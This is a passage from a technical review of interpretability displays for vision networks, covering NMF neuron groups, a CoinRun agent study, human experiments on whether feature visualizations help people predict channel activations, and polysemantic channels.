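
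*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) adopts the limit of 32 and notes that accuracy was highest with eight. The difference was only about one percentage point, while individual scores varied by more than 20, so the time saved is a better reason to use eight. Most of the paper's own explanations have eight concepts or fewer.

Longer lists can also contain more mistakes. *Clarity* (2026) describes a photograph of chaparral, a kind of shrubland, to which 13 concepts applied. One model selected 20 concepts, of which 10 were correct. Another selected 54, of which 11 were correct, so a viewer would have to read 34 more entries to gain one more correct concept.

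All these concepts had names. The limit for synthetic pictures, which a viewer first has to interpret, could be lower.

### Hiding, shrinking and filtering

Adding up attributions over positions or channels shortens the display but hides opposing effects, as the previous section showed. Even one total per channel may be too many numbers to read. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that examining all the channels with slight effects on the output would take hours.

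The simplest remedy is to show one position at a time, as Lucid's semantic dictionary does when the viewer moves the cursor. The viewer can still see any position, but has to remember the other 195 and move back and forth to compare two.

A threshold is almost as easy to apply. If the dictionary showed only activations above 100, a patch of blank wall might have no entries. The threshold would also remove the whisker channel from the invented example in the previous section, because its activation was only 50, even though it had the largest attribution to "tiger cat".

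Scaling each cell of an activation grid by the length of its activation vector makes weak positions less conspicuous without removing them. It still requires generating all 196 synthetic pictures first. Like a threshold, it can lead readers to overlook important positions, because a small response can matter a lot.

Filtering by class solves that problem by keeping only the channels with the largest attributions to the classes of interest. It needs an extra gradient calculation for each class, and the viewer must know which classes to choose. A filter for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" could hide a channel for watermarks that matters only for a third class.

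### Six groups in place of 528 channels

Grouping takes more work but doesn't have to discard everything outside a short list. Many channels and positions are active together. On the puppy's head, for example, channels for ears, fur and snouts might all respond at the same 20 positions, and a viewer could treat them as one group.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which the activation grid notebook uses to align similar cells, looks for such groups. It starts by flattening the layer into a table *V* with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. With six groups, it approximates each activation as

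*a*ₖ(*x*, *y*) ≈ *s*₁(*x*, *y*) *p*₁ₖ + *s*₂(*x*, *y*) *p*₂ₖ + … + *s*₆(*x*, *y*) *p*₆ₖ

Here *s*ⱼ is a map of where group *j* is present, and *p*ⱼ is a list of how strongly each channel belongs to that group. In matrix form this is *V* ≈ *SP*. The algorithm finds the maps and lists that minimize the sum of squared errors without using negative numbers.

An invented layer with four positions and three channels shows how this works.

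| Position | Ear | Fur | Whiskers | Weight of group A | Weight of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's head | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Edge of puppy's head | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kitten's head | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Where the heads meet | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |

Group A has the channel list (4, 2, 0) and group B has (0, 3, 6). Multiplying the lists by the weights and adding the results reproduces every activation exactly. The fur channel belongs to both groups, and the position where the heads meet contains both groups.

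Doubling all of a group's weights and halving every value in its channel list would give the same activations. Brightness within a map therefore shows where its group is stronger or weaker, but comparing brightness between maps may be meaningless.

At mixed4d, each group needs 196 numbers for its map and 528 for its channel list, or 724 in total. Six groups need 4,344, about 4 percent of the original table. Lucid's notebook for neuron groups turns these numbers into images. It draws each group's map in its own color and generates one synthetic picture per group, using the channel list as the target. The viewer sees six pictures and six maps for the whole layer, and pointing at a picture isolates its map on the photograph.

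The notebook also prints each group's attribution to the two classes for the photograph of the puppy and the kitten. It numbers the groups from left to right by where their maps peak.

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
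| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

Groups 1 and 2 provide nearly all the evidence for the dog over the cat, and groups 5 and 6 favor the cat. Group 4 supports both classes about equally, so it hardly affects the choice between them. Six group attributions are much easier to take in than 528 channel attributions, and the maps still show the locations. However, the six groups don't reproduce all of the activation, and the notebook doesn't print the attribution of the part they miss.

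### Why the numbers can't be negative

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a more familiar way to compress a table than NMF, and it allows negative numbers. On the invented layer, it could use one direction for what the animals share and another for "more ear, fewer whiskers", then subtract the second to describe the kitten. A viewer would have to imagine subtracting one picture from another. NMF can only add its groups together, so they tend to be parts of a whole. Excluding negative numbers also suits InceptionV1, whose activations are never negative.

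The 2018 article reports from experience that the constraint makes groups more independent and meaningful, but less efficient at representing the activations. Later measurements support both claims. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) compared NMF with PCA and with k-means clustering, which assigns each activation vector to a single group. On the last layer of ResNet50, the relative error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. The study also tested whether the same groups reappeared across different subsets of the photographs. PCA was by far the least stable, with an instability score of 0.38, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means.

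In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could recognize the groups. They highlighted part of a photograph and asked participants which of five rows of example images showed the same thing. Guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
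|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three cases, but its advantage over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The 157 participants were split into nine groups, so smaller differences would have been hard to detect. The examples were real photographs, so the results are good evidence for the factorization but not for synthetic pictures of the groups it produces.

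### How many groups, and what they leave out

No formula gives the right number of groups. Lucid's notebook uses six for the puppy and kitten and five for a photograph of flowers. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, tried 5 to 50 groups on a late layer of ResNet-34. The groups captured the evidence for the network's predictions much better as their number rose to 25, after which the gains leveled off. Those groups had to describe a whole class of photographs, so a single photograph may need fewer.

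Twenty-five is still well above the eight or so items that people handle comfortably. One compromise would be to calculate 25 groups, show the few with the largest attributions and combine the rest into a single bar.

Changing the number of groups can also change all of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that PCA keeps its existing directions when it adds another, while NMF fits all its groups again. The groups can also depend on NMF's starting values. Lucid and Lucent both pass the flattened table to scikit-learn, a general machine learning library, whose NMF can start from random numbers. Running it several times and comparing the groups is a quick check.

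The usual measure of what the groups leave out is the squared error as a share of the table's total:

|*V* − *SP*|² / |*V*|²

The dropped channels can be important even when the value is low. In the previous section's example, the ear, snout and whisker channels had activations of 200, 100 and 50. Dropping the whisker channel removes only 4.8 percent of the squared length but changes the position's total attribution to "tiger cat" from 1.5 to −1.5.

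A better test puts the reconstructed table *SP* back into the network in place of *V* and runs the remaining layers. Zhang and colleagues measure how often the predicted class stays the same and how much its score changes. Bhusal and colleagues also compare the full set of class probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ *P*(*c*) log(*P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*)), summed over all classes *c*

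*P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after the replacement, and the divergence is zero if they are identical. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, Zhang's method reconstructed the activations more accurately than CRAFT (a squared error of 0.296 against 0.451) but changed the predictions more (a divergence of 0.359 against 0.240). In another test, the network classified every photograph of a train correctly with its original activations, but only 40 percent of them with CRAFT's reconstruction.

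FACE adds the divergence to the quantity that NMF minimizes, and it preserved the correct class for every photograph in that test. Its groups can look less natural, and Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether viewers understand them. For a neuron-group display, printing the predictions before and after reconstruction next to the pictures would be enough to show viewers when the groups leave something out.

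### Reusing groups on another photograph

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calculates new groups for every photograph and warns that reusing them on other photographs would not work well. The channel lists record which detectors happened to respond together in one image, and those detectors may not respond together in the next.

Suppose we apply groups A and B to a photograph of a fur coat, with activations of 0 for ears, 3 for fur and 0 for whiskers. Neither group contains fur alone, so the best combination is a quarter of A plus a sixth of B, which gives (1, 1, 1). The display would then wrongly indicate ears and whiskers.

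Finding the best non-negative weights while keeping the lists fixed is called non-negative least squares. *Sparks of Explainability* uses it to describe new photographs with groups learned from many earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues also learn their lists from a whole class and then reuse them. Lists from a broad collection can therefore be reused, and the 2018 warning applies only to groups from a single photograph. The features of sparse autoencoders can also be reused. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats these autoencoders as the same kind of factorization with different constraints.

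Groups from two layers may not match either, even for the same photograph. A head group in a later layer might draw on parts of several earlier groups. To make the groups compatible, the 2018 article splits each earlier activation among the later groups in proportion to the absolute value of its attribution to each. For example, an activation of 200 with attributions of 3 and −1 to two later groups would become entries of 150 and 50. NMF then factorizes the enlarged table. The article presents this method as a first attempt that others may improve on.

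### Activations, gradients or attributions

NMF can also factorize other tables of the same size, and the choice of table determines which errors count most. Factorizing activations gives priority to what the layer detected. In the example, an error in the ear's activation of 200 can add much more to the total error than losing the whiskers altogether.

Attributions emphasize what produced the current output. For "tiger cat", the whiskers count most. The groups depend on the chosen class, so they have to be recalculated for a different one.

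Gradients give priority to what would change the output. A wheel channel can have a large gradient in a photograph without wheels, because activating it would alter the class scores. Groups based on gradients may therefore contain things the layer didn't detect, which would be confusing in a display meant to show detections.

Gradients and attributions can be negative, so NMF can't use them directly. One solution is to put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. An attribution of −2 becomes 0 in the positive row and 2 in the negative row, and a photograph's table grows from 196 rows to 392.

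### Groups in a game-playing network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Understanding RL Vision*, the main later application of these displays. They studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. The network receives one frame of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and outputs a probability for each of nine actions, along with a value that estimates the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for delay.

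The researchers calculated one set of groups from a few thousand frames of the third convolutional layer, with a row for every position in every frame. Reusing the groups across frames is more reasonable here than for photographs, because the same few objects appear throughout the game. When there were only a few groups, those based on attribution to the value were more useful than those based on activations. With four groups, they identified one for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for the agent or enemies moving right.

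Most groups consisted almost entirely of one channel, so NMF was mainly selecting important channels, which is easier than untangling mixed ones. In some unusual frames, much of the attribution lay outside all the groups, and the interface displayed it as a separate "residual". Lucid's notebook would benefit from displaying a residual too.

Beyond the first layer of this network, feature visualization produced only clouds of color, even after the researchers changed the random transformations, penalized extreme colors and retrained the network on more varied graphics. They think the network recognizes objects from small arrangements of pixels, a method that works within the game but gives unpredictable results on other images. They used dataset examples instead, illustrating each group with patches from the frames where it was strongest.

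They also made a display with one patch per position. For each position, the code finds the frame in which a group responds most strongly there and puts the patch from that frame in the same place in the display. The display resembles an activation grid, but it shows one group across many frames instead of every channel in one frame. For the coin group, the left half was mostly transparent because coins never appear there. White squares in the upper left corner revealed that the group also responds to a marker that shows the character's speed. An ordinary list of top examples could easily have missed this second response.

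The groups were not always readable. Two researchers rated the features of networks trained on different numbers of game levels. On average, they considered about 84 percent of features interpretable after training on 100,000 levels, but only 20 percent after training on 100. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 percent, so the ratings are a rough guide at best.

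To test their interpretations, Hilton and colleagues edited the network to ignore a group. If *v* is the group's channel list and *a* an activation vector, the edit makes the next layer receive

*a* − (*a* · *v* / |*v*|²) *v*

This removes the part of *a* that points in the group's direction. For a group with one channel, it sets that channel to zero. If the group detects buzzsaws, the edited network should run into buzzsaws more often and otherwise play as before. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

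| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without buzzsaw group | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without left-moving enemy group | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Both edits had the predicted effect, though the second also increased collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction. These results are much stronger evidence for the labels than a convincing picture, since a wrong label would probably have led to a different kind of failure than the one predicted.

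The network evidently also had ways to detect buzzsaws outside the group that the interface had identified. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.2 percent of levels because of them, so removing the group produced only about 39 percent of the possible increase in these failures. Repeating the edit never produced much more than half of that increase without harming the network's other abilities.

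## How well people predict a network from its feature visualizations

A semantic dictionary is informative only if viewers can tell from a channel's picture what the channel responds to. An activation grid requires the same skill, but merges many channels into one picture. Since 2020, researchers have measured this skill by showing people pictures of a channel and asking them to predict how strongly other images activate it. People usually do better than chance with synthetic pictures, but dataset examples help them about as much or more. Most of these tests were easier than reading a semantic dictionary.

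### Choosing the photograph that activates a channel

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such experiments on hidden channels, using InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw one ImageNet photograph that activates a channel very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one. The participant also saw nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These were either feature visualizations made with the 2017 recipe or dataset examples. Guessing would be correct half the time.

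The 10 participants in the first experiment were 82 percent accurate with synthetic pictures, 92 percent with dataset examples and close to 50 percent with no references. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples and were more often certain when they were right. This surprised the researchers, who had included the dataset examples only as a simple baseline.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, also tried smaller sets of references.

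| References | Synthetic pictures | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong | 65% | 73% |

The last row is the most relevant to a semantic dictionary, which shows one synthetic picture per channel and no weak examples. Some of the correct answers behind that 65 percent were lucky guesses. If viewers either know the answer or guess, the share of answers they know is twice the accuracy minus 100 percent. People would then know the answer 30 percent of the time from a single synthetic picture and 46 percent of the time from a single photograph. Both figures are low for a test that the researchers designed to get the best possible performance.

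The table also shows that the often-quoted 82 percent may be too high. The same kind of display gave only 72 percent in the second experiment, while the result for photographs barely changed. With so few participants, the size of the gap is uncertain, but photographs gave better results in every presentation the researchers tried.

People who knew feature visualization, or at least convolutional networks, did about as well as lay people, with no significant difference. Results were also similar whether the researchers picked channels at random or chose ones with especially clear pictures. This is some evidence that published examples are not unusually easy, although nearly all the hand-picked channels came from one branch of the Inception blocks.

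In interviews, participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic pictures were, and a few called them exhausting to understand. Easy channels tended to have clear object parts or shapes, while difficult ones often had very varied reference images or responded to something that matched no human concept. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer at all, so a correct choice doesn't prove that the participant could say what the channel detects.

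One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. The reply seems right for semantic dictionaries, which are meant to explain photographs.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

This test did not directly address the main argument for synthetic pictures, that they isolate what causes a channel to respond. In the earlier example of the dog with a tennis ball, someone who sees a synthetic picture of a ball should know that covering the ball will lower the activation more than covering the dog.

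Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can use feature visualizations to predict a channel's activation. They took photographs that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, covering a different square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy. They placed one square to make the activation as low as possible and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

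The experiment had 323 crowd workers, and each saw only one kind of reference. Accuracy was 68 percent with nine synthetic pictures and 60 percent with no references. Three alternatives gave 66 to 67 percent:

- nine dataset examples
- five dataset examples and four synthetic pictures
- nine dataset examples with everything blurred except the most important patch

Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

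The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the utility of an explanation as

*P*(correct prediction with the explanation) − *P*(correct prediction without it)

By this measure, the synthetic pictures improved accuracy by 8 percentage points and the alternatives by 6 or 7. This small benefit is less impressive when compared with some simple rules that use no references. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object was correct about 63 percent of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky.

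These results are evidence against the claim that synthetic pictures help viewers understand causes better than photographs do. The pictures may still isolate causes, since a picture could contain only what raises the activation and yet be too strange for a viewer to use.

The test was also coarse, because the square covers about 16 percent of InceptionV1's input and could hide a dog's ear and eye together. Isolation should help most when a viewer has to decide between two such neighboring features. The blurred photographs, which isolated the important patch directly, gave no advantage either, so this kind of precision may not help on this test. Synthetic pictures can still correct individual mistakes, as with the InceptionV1 channel that seems to detect clocks but responds to curves.

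Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often participants made the same choices, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Average values reached only about 0.4, and people who saw synthetic pictures agreed relatively little with one another. Two viewers of the same semantic dictionary may therefore understand it differently.

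### Better pictures: MACO and VITAL

Both experiments used the 2017 recipe, and later methods produce more natural pictures. Fel and colleagues ran a similar occlusion test on pictures made with their own method, MACO. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each participant saw pictures from the older Fourier method, MACO pictures, MACO pictures with a mask that makes unimportant areas transparent, or no pictures. The participants answered questions about 19 output classes in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer).

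The researchers compared the groups by their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The last column converts each difference in log-odds into a multiple of that ratio. The last row follows from the other rows.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Ratio of right to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MACO and no pictures | 0.92 | 2.5 times as high |
| MACO with mask and no pictures | 0.69 | 2.0 times as high |
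| MACO and Fourier | 0.66 | 1.9 times as high |
| MACO with mask and Fourier | 0.43 | 1.5 times as high |
| Fourier and no pictures | 0.26 | 1.3 times as high |

If people without pictures were right 60 percent of the time, as in the 2021 experiment, Fourier pictures would raise that to 66 percent and MACO pictures to 79 percent. The mask did not significantly change the results.

Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks and the older method does not. The first claim is well supported, but the second is slightly too strong, because the difference between Fourier pictures and no pictures may be real even though it was not statistically significant. That difference is about twice the standard error of the other comparisons and similar in size to the small benefit found in 2021.

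The bigger limitation for semantic dictionaries is that the experiment used pictures of output classes, while semantic dictionaries use pictures of hidden channels. Someone who recognizes a hot dog in a picture of the class "hot dog" knows which part of the photograph matters, but a hidden channel may respond to a texture or shape that has no name. The experiment also had no group that saw dataset examples, so it doesn't show whether MACO pictures are better than photographs.

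*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested hidden channels. Its method takes photographs or crops that activate a channel strongly and records the distribution of activations they produce in earlier layers. It then optimizes an image to produce a similar distribution, rather than to maximize the channel's activation. The code weights the earlier activations by their relevance to the channel. Otherwise, the picture for a dog-ear channel might include grass just because dogs often stand on it.

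In a prediction test with 42 people and nine hidden channels of ResNet50, participants gave 120 correct answers out of 126 with VITAL (95 percent), 112 with MACO (89 percent) and 110 with the Fourier method (87 percent). The researchers report no group without pictures, so the high scores are hard to interpret. In a pilot for the MACO experiment, people without pictures were right 83 percent of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. Fel and colleagues then changed where they put that square.

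In a separate survey, 58 people rated VITAL's pictures of hidden channels as more similar than MACO's to photographs that activate those channels. The comparison almost inevitably favors VITAL, because VITAL imitates the statistics of such photographs. This imitation also makes it harder to tell whether a detail is needed to activate the channel or merely comes from the reference photographs.

VITAL is promising for hidden channels, but the evidence is still limited. Görgün and colleagues themselves report that participants had low confidence in some of these pictures. VITAL is also slow, taking two to three minutes per hidden channel. Making the pictures one at a time for a layer with 528 channels would take 18 to 26 hours.

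### Larger and newer networks

Better pictures might not be necessary if newer networks had channels that were easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) looked for this improvement in nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. The researchers used the 2020 test with 18 reference images and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 channels and similar units.

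None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With dataset examples, people were around 80 percent accurate for all nine networks, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse than InceptionV1. With synthetic pictures, accuracy tended to be lower for networks that classify images better. Dataset examples were more helpful than synthetic pictures for every network. Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples made its synthetic pictures more helpful, but dataset examples were still far better.

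The researchers then made the question slightly harder for two of the networks. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones at the 99th percentile of a channel's activations and matching ones from the weak end, but kept the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were dataset examples and almost to chance when they were synthetic pictures.

This is probably the most worrying result for semantic dictionaries, because the top entries in a dictionary are more likely to be around the 99th percentile than at the extremes used in the easy test. In an average photograph, about 1 percent of a layer's channels, or about five of the 528 in mixed4d, are above their own 99th percentile. A channel's score on the easy test was also a poor guide to how much its score would drop on the harder one.

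Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 channels this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore developed an automated score, which correlates well with the human results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automated measures of how clearly a channel's examples share a theme and whether they have several unrelated themes. Viewers could use such scores to spot dictionary entries that are hard to interpret, but a high score would not mean that a particular interpretation is correct.

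### Finding the answer by elimination

In 2026, researchers found a flaw in the test that uses strong and weak references. If all the weak references show corn, a participant can reject the photograph of corn without knowing what the channel responds to.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters by keeping the weak references and replacing the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the channel's range, which give little information about what it detects. Accuracy should have fallen to 50 percent, but it was 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer.

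In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and the vision transformer 80 percent. Against these new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 percentage points above chance and the vision transformer is 26 points above, which reverses their order. The 2023 ranking of networks is therefore less certain than it seemed, especially where the differences are small.

The comparison between synthetic pictures and photographs is more reliable. Some of the photographs' advantage could come from weak references that are easier to recognize, but photographs also did better when participants saw only one strong image, which elimination can't explain. The finding that accuracy drops on less extreme photographs also stands, though elimination may explain some of the drop, since the weak photographs in the harder test were less extreme too.

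Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. In one, participants click the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to be active. In the other, they describe the feature in words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Before answering, they see a MACO picture, nine dataset examples and heatmaps of where the feature is active in those examples.

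The features came from sparse autoencoders. An earlier study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), had compared such learned features with single channels. The new experiment included six vision transformers and 377 participants who passed the quality checks. Two of the models were supervised, which means they learned from labeled images, and four were general-purpose foundation models.

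In the table, a location score of 50 means a click landed where the feature's activation is average, and 100 means it landed on the peak. A higher agreement score means different people's descriptions were more similar.

| Network | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
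| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models were harder to interpret than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. This supports the 2023 conclusion that progress in computer vision has not made networks easier to interpret. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for both location and agreement, so viewers' confidence is not a reliable sign that they have understood a picture.

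Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored better. The 2023 experiment had found no such reliable relationship among individual channels. The newer correlation is high, at 0.91, but it is based on only six networks, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

The location score depends on heatmaps that estimate where each feature is active. With a different kind of heatmap, the scores fell by 6 to 14 points, but the supervised ViT-B stayed in first place. A more important limitation for choosing which pictures to use is that everyone saw the synthetic picture, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

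### What the experiments did not test

None of these studies showed people a semantic dictionary or an activation grid. The clicking task comes closest to a dictionary because it involves positions, but participants look for the position of a known feature rather than finding out what the layer detected at a known position, as they would with a dictionary.

The InceptionV1 experiments also measured a channel's average activation over the whole photograph. Suppose a channel in mixed4d has an activation of 300 at one position in a photograph and zero at the other 195. Its average is about 1.5. If its activation is 10 at every position in a second photograph, its average there is 10. These tests would count the second photograph as the stronger one, but a semantic dictionary could list the channel first at one position in the first photograph and leave it out of the second.

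Participants also judged one channel at a time, whereas a semantic dictionary shows four that the viewer has to combine. Seeing the four together could make the task easier, since pictures of an ear, a snout and fur suggest a dog's head. It could also lead a viewer to misread an ambiguous fourth picture as another part of the dog.

There is even less evidence about activation grids. The closest evidence comes from the patch experiments with activation atlases, in which the researchers chose which pictures to test. A direct test could show people one cell of a grid and two positions in the photograph, and ask which position the cell came from. A similar test for dictionaries could show four entries instead of a cell. Both positions should contain similar things, such as two parts of the same dog, so that people can't answer just by recognizing an animal.

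### Which pictures to show

The clearest lesson from the experiments is that a semantic dictionary should show photographs from the dataset beside every synthetic picture. Photographs worked better in the tests with strong and weak images and about as well in the occlusion test. The synthetic pictures are still useful because they can reveal that the photographs share something irrelevant. In the occlusion test, a mix of both kinds did no better than either alone, so the reason to show both is to catch mistakes rather than to raise average accuracy.

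If there is room for more images, they should mostly be photographs. When people saw nine strong and nine weak references instead of one strong one, their accuracy rose from 73 to 91 percent with photographs, but only from 65 to 72 percent with synthetic pictures. Nine photographs for each of four channels would be 36 images, which is too many to show at once. A sensible compromise is to show one synthetic picture and two or three photographs per channel, with the rest available on request, though no experiment has tested this exact number.

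At least one of the photographs should activate the channel about as strongly as the position the viewer is examining, because extreme examples were a poor guide even to photographs at the 99th percentile. If an entry has an activation of 100 and the channel's maximum is 1,500, photographs with activations near 100 are more relevant than the most extreme ones.

Weak examples are less important than the early results suggested. They improved accuracy, and three of Borowski's participants said they relied on them, but some of that benefit came from ruling out one of two photographs, a choice that readers of a dictionary don't have to make. Weak examples still help to check a specific interpretation. If photographs of dogs are among the weakest for a supposed dog channel, the interpretation is wrong or incomplete. Weak examples could therefore be available on request too.

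For InceptionV1, the existing synthetic pictures are adequate as a supplement to photographs. For deeper networks, MACO is a better default, and VITAL may be worth the extra time for a few hidden channels.

A test of a new display should include a group that sees no pictures, because people can often guess well without them. Asking about many channels is also better than asking many questions about a few. In a pilot with 80 channels, Colin and colleagues found that a random 60 gave almost the same average score as the full set, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. When they kept all 80 but used only three answers about one image for each, the standard deviation was about 0.028.

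## Where the displays misreport the layer, and how to check

A viewer can recognize everything in a display's pictures and still misunderstand what the layer detected. Some channels respond to things that their pictures leave out, and the cause of a response may lie well outside the cell that shows it. The display gives a weak response the same vivid picture as a strong one. Synthetic pictures also may not activate the network the way photographs do. Most of these problems are easy to check for with a few extra runs of the network.

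### One picture for several meanings

Channel 55 in mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. *Feature Visualization* presents it as one of several channels that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". Researchers now call such channels polysemantic.

A semantic dictionary has only one picture per channel. If the picture for channel 55 looked mostly like a cat's face, it could appear at the top of the list when the viewer pointed at a parked car. The viewer might conclude that the network had mistaken the car for a cat, although the channel normally responds to cars too.

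The usual explanation for polysemantic channels is superposition. A network has more features to represent than channels, so it stores them as overlapping combinations, and each channel takes part in several unrelated features. Some researchers dispute this explanation, but the problem for the viewer is the same whatever the cause.

Other double meanings are less strange. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes two channels in the same layer of a version of InceptionV1 trained to recognize scenes. One responds to horses and dogs, and the other to jets and white ellipsoids. Jets and ellipsoids can both look like smooth white shapes, so the second channel may have a single meaning that English has no word for.

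Diverse pictures are the quickest check, and for channel 55 they show all three meanings. They can also contain stray details, so a viewer should accept a second meaning only if photographs confirm it.

These photographs should come from the channel's whole range of activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a channel in ResNet-50 that responds most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the photographs that activate it most would probably miss the animals. Another channel responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different activation levels.

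Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much the weaker responses matter. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss, the error score that training reduces. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly each one activated the channel, and calculated how much of the total change came from the top of the ranking.

| Photographs included, strongest first | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last group of layers |
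|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each of the top 100 photographs had about 7.6 times the average effect, but together they accounted for only 1.5 percent of the total. The measure counts changes in either direction, so thousands of tiny changes that have little to do with the channel's meaning may make up a large share of the total. Even so, the strongest examples describe only a small part of what a channel does.

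*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests two remedies. A dictionary could show diverse pictures for each channel or replace the channels with other directions that have clearer meanings.

This problem should affect activation grids less. At the position of a car, channels for wheels and windows are probably active along with channel 55. The optimizer should produce a car there, because a car activates all of these channels and a cat activates only channel 55. If the dictionary entry for a channel shows a cat and the grid cell at the same position shows a car, the channel may well be polysemantic.

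### Channels or random directions

Because some channels are polysemantic, channels may not be sensible units. Any weighted combination of channels is also a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the code can synthesize a picture for it. According to *Feature Visualization*, a team led by Christian Szegedy found in 2013 that random directions seemed just as meaningful as single channels. If that were generally true, a semantic dictionary's choice of channels over other directions would be arbitrary.

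Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activation vectors of a 256-channel layer in an AlexNet, also trained to recognize scenes. A rotation replaces the channels with the same number of combinations of those channels and loses no information. For example, rotating the two-channel vector (3, 4) clockwise by 45 degrees gives about (4.95, 0.71), and rotating it back recovers the original.

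The researchers compared the strongest responses in each direction with a collection of images labeled for 1,197 concepts, such as colors, materials and objects. They then counted the concepts that matched at least one direction. After a random rotation, this count fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

The rotation did not make the layer less useful for classification. When the researchers retrained the later layers, the network reached 51.9 percent accuracy with the original channels and 51.7 percent with the rotated ones. Training therefore seems to give individual channels clearer meanings than the task requires.

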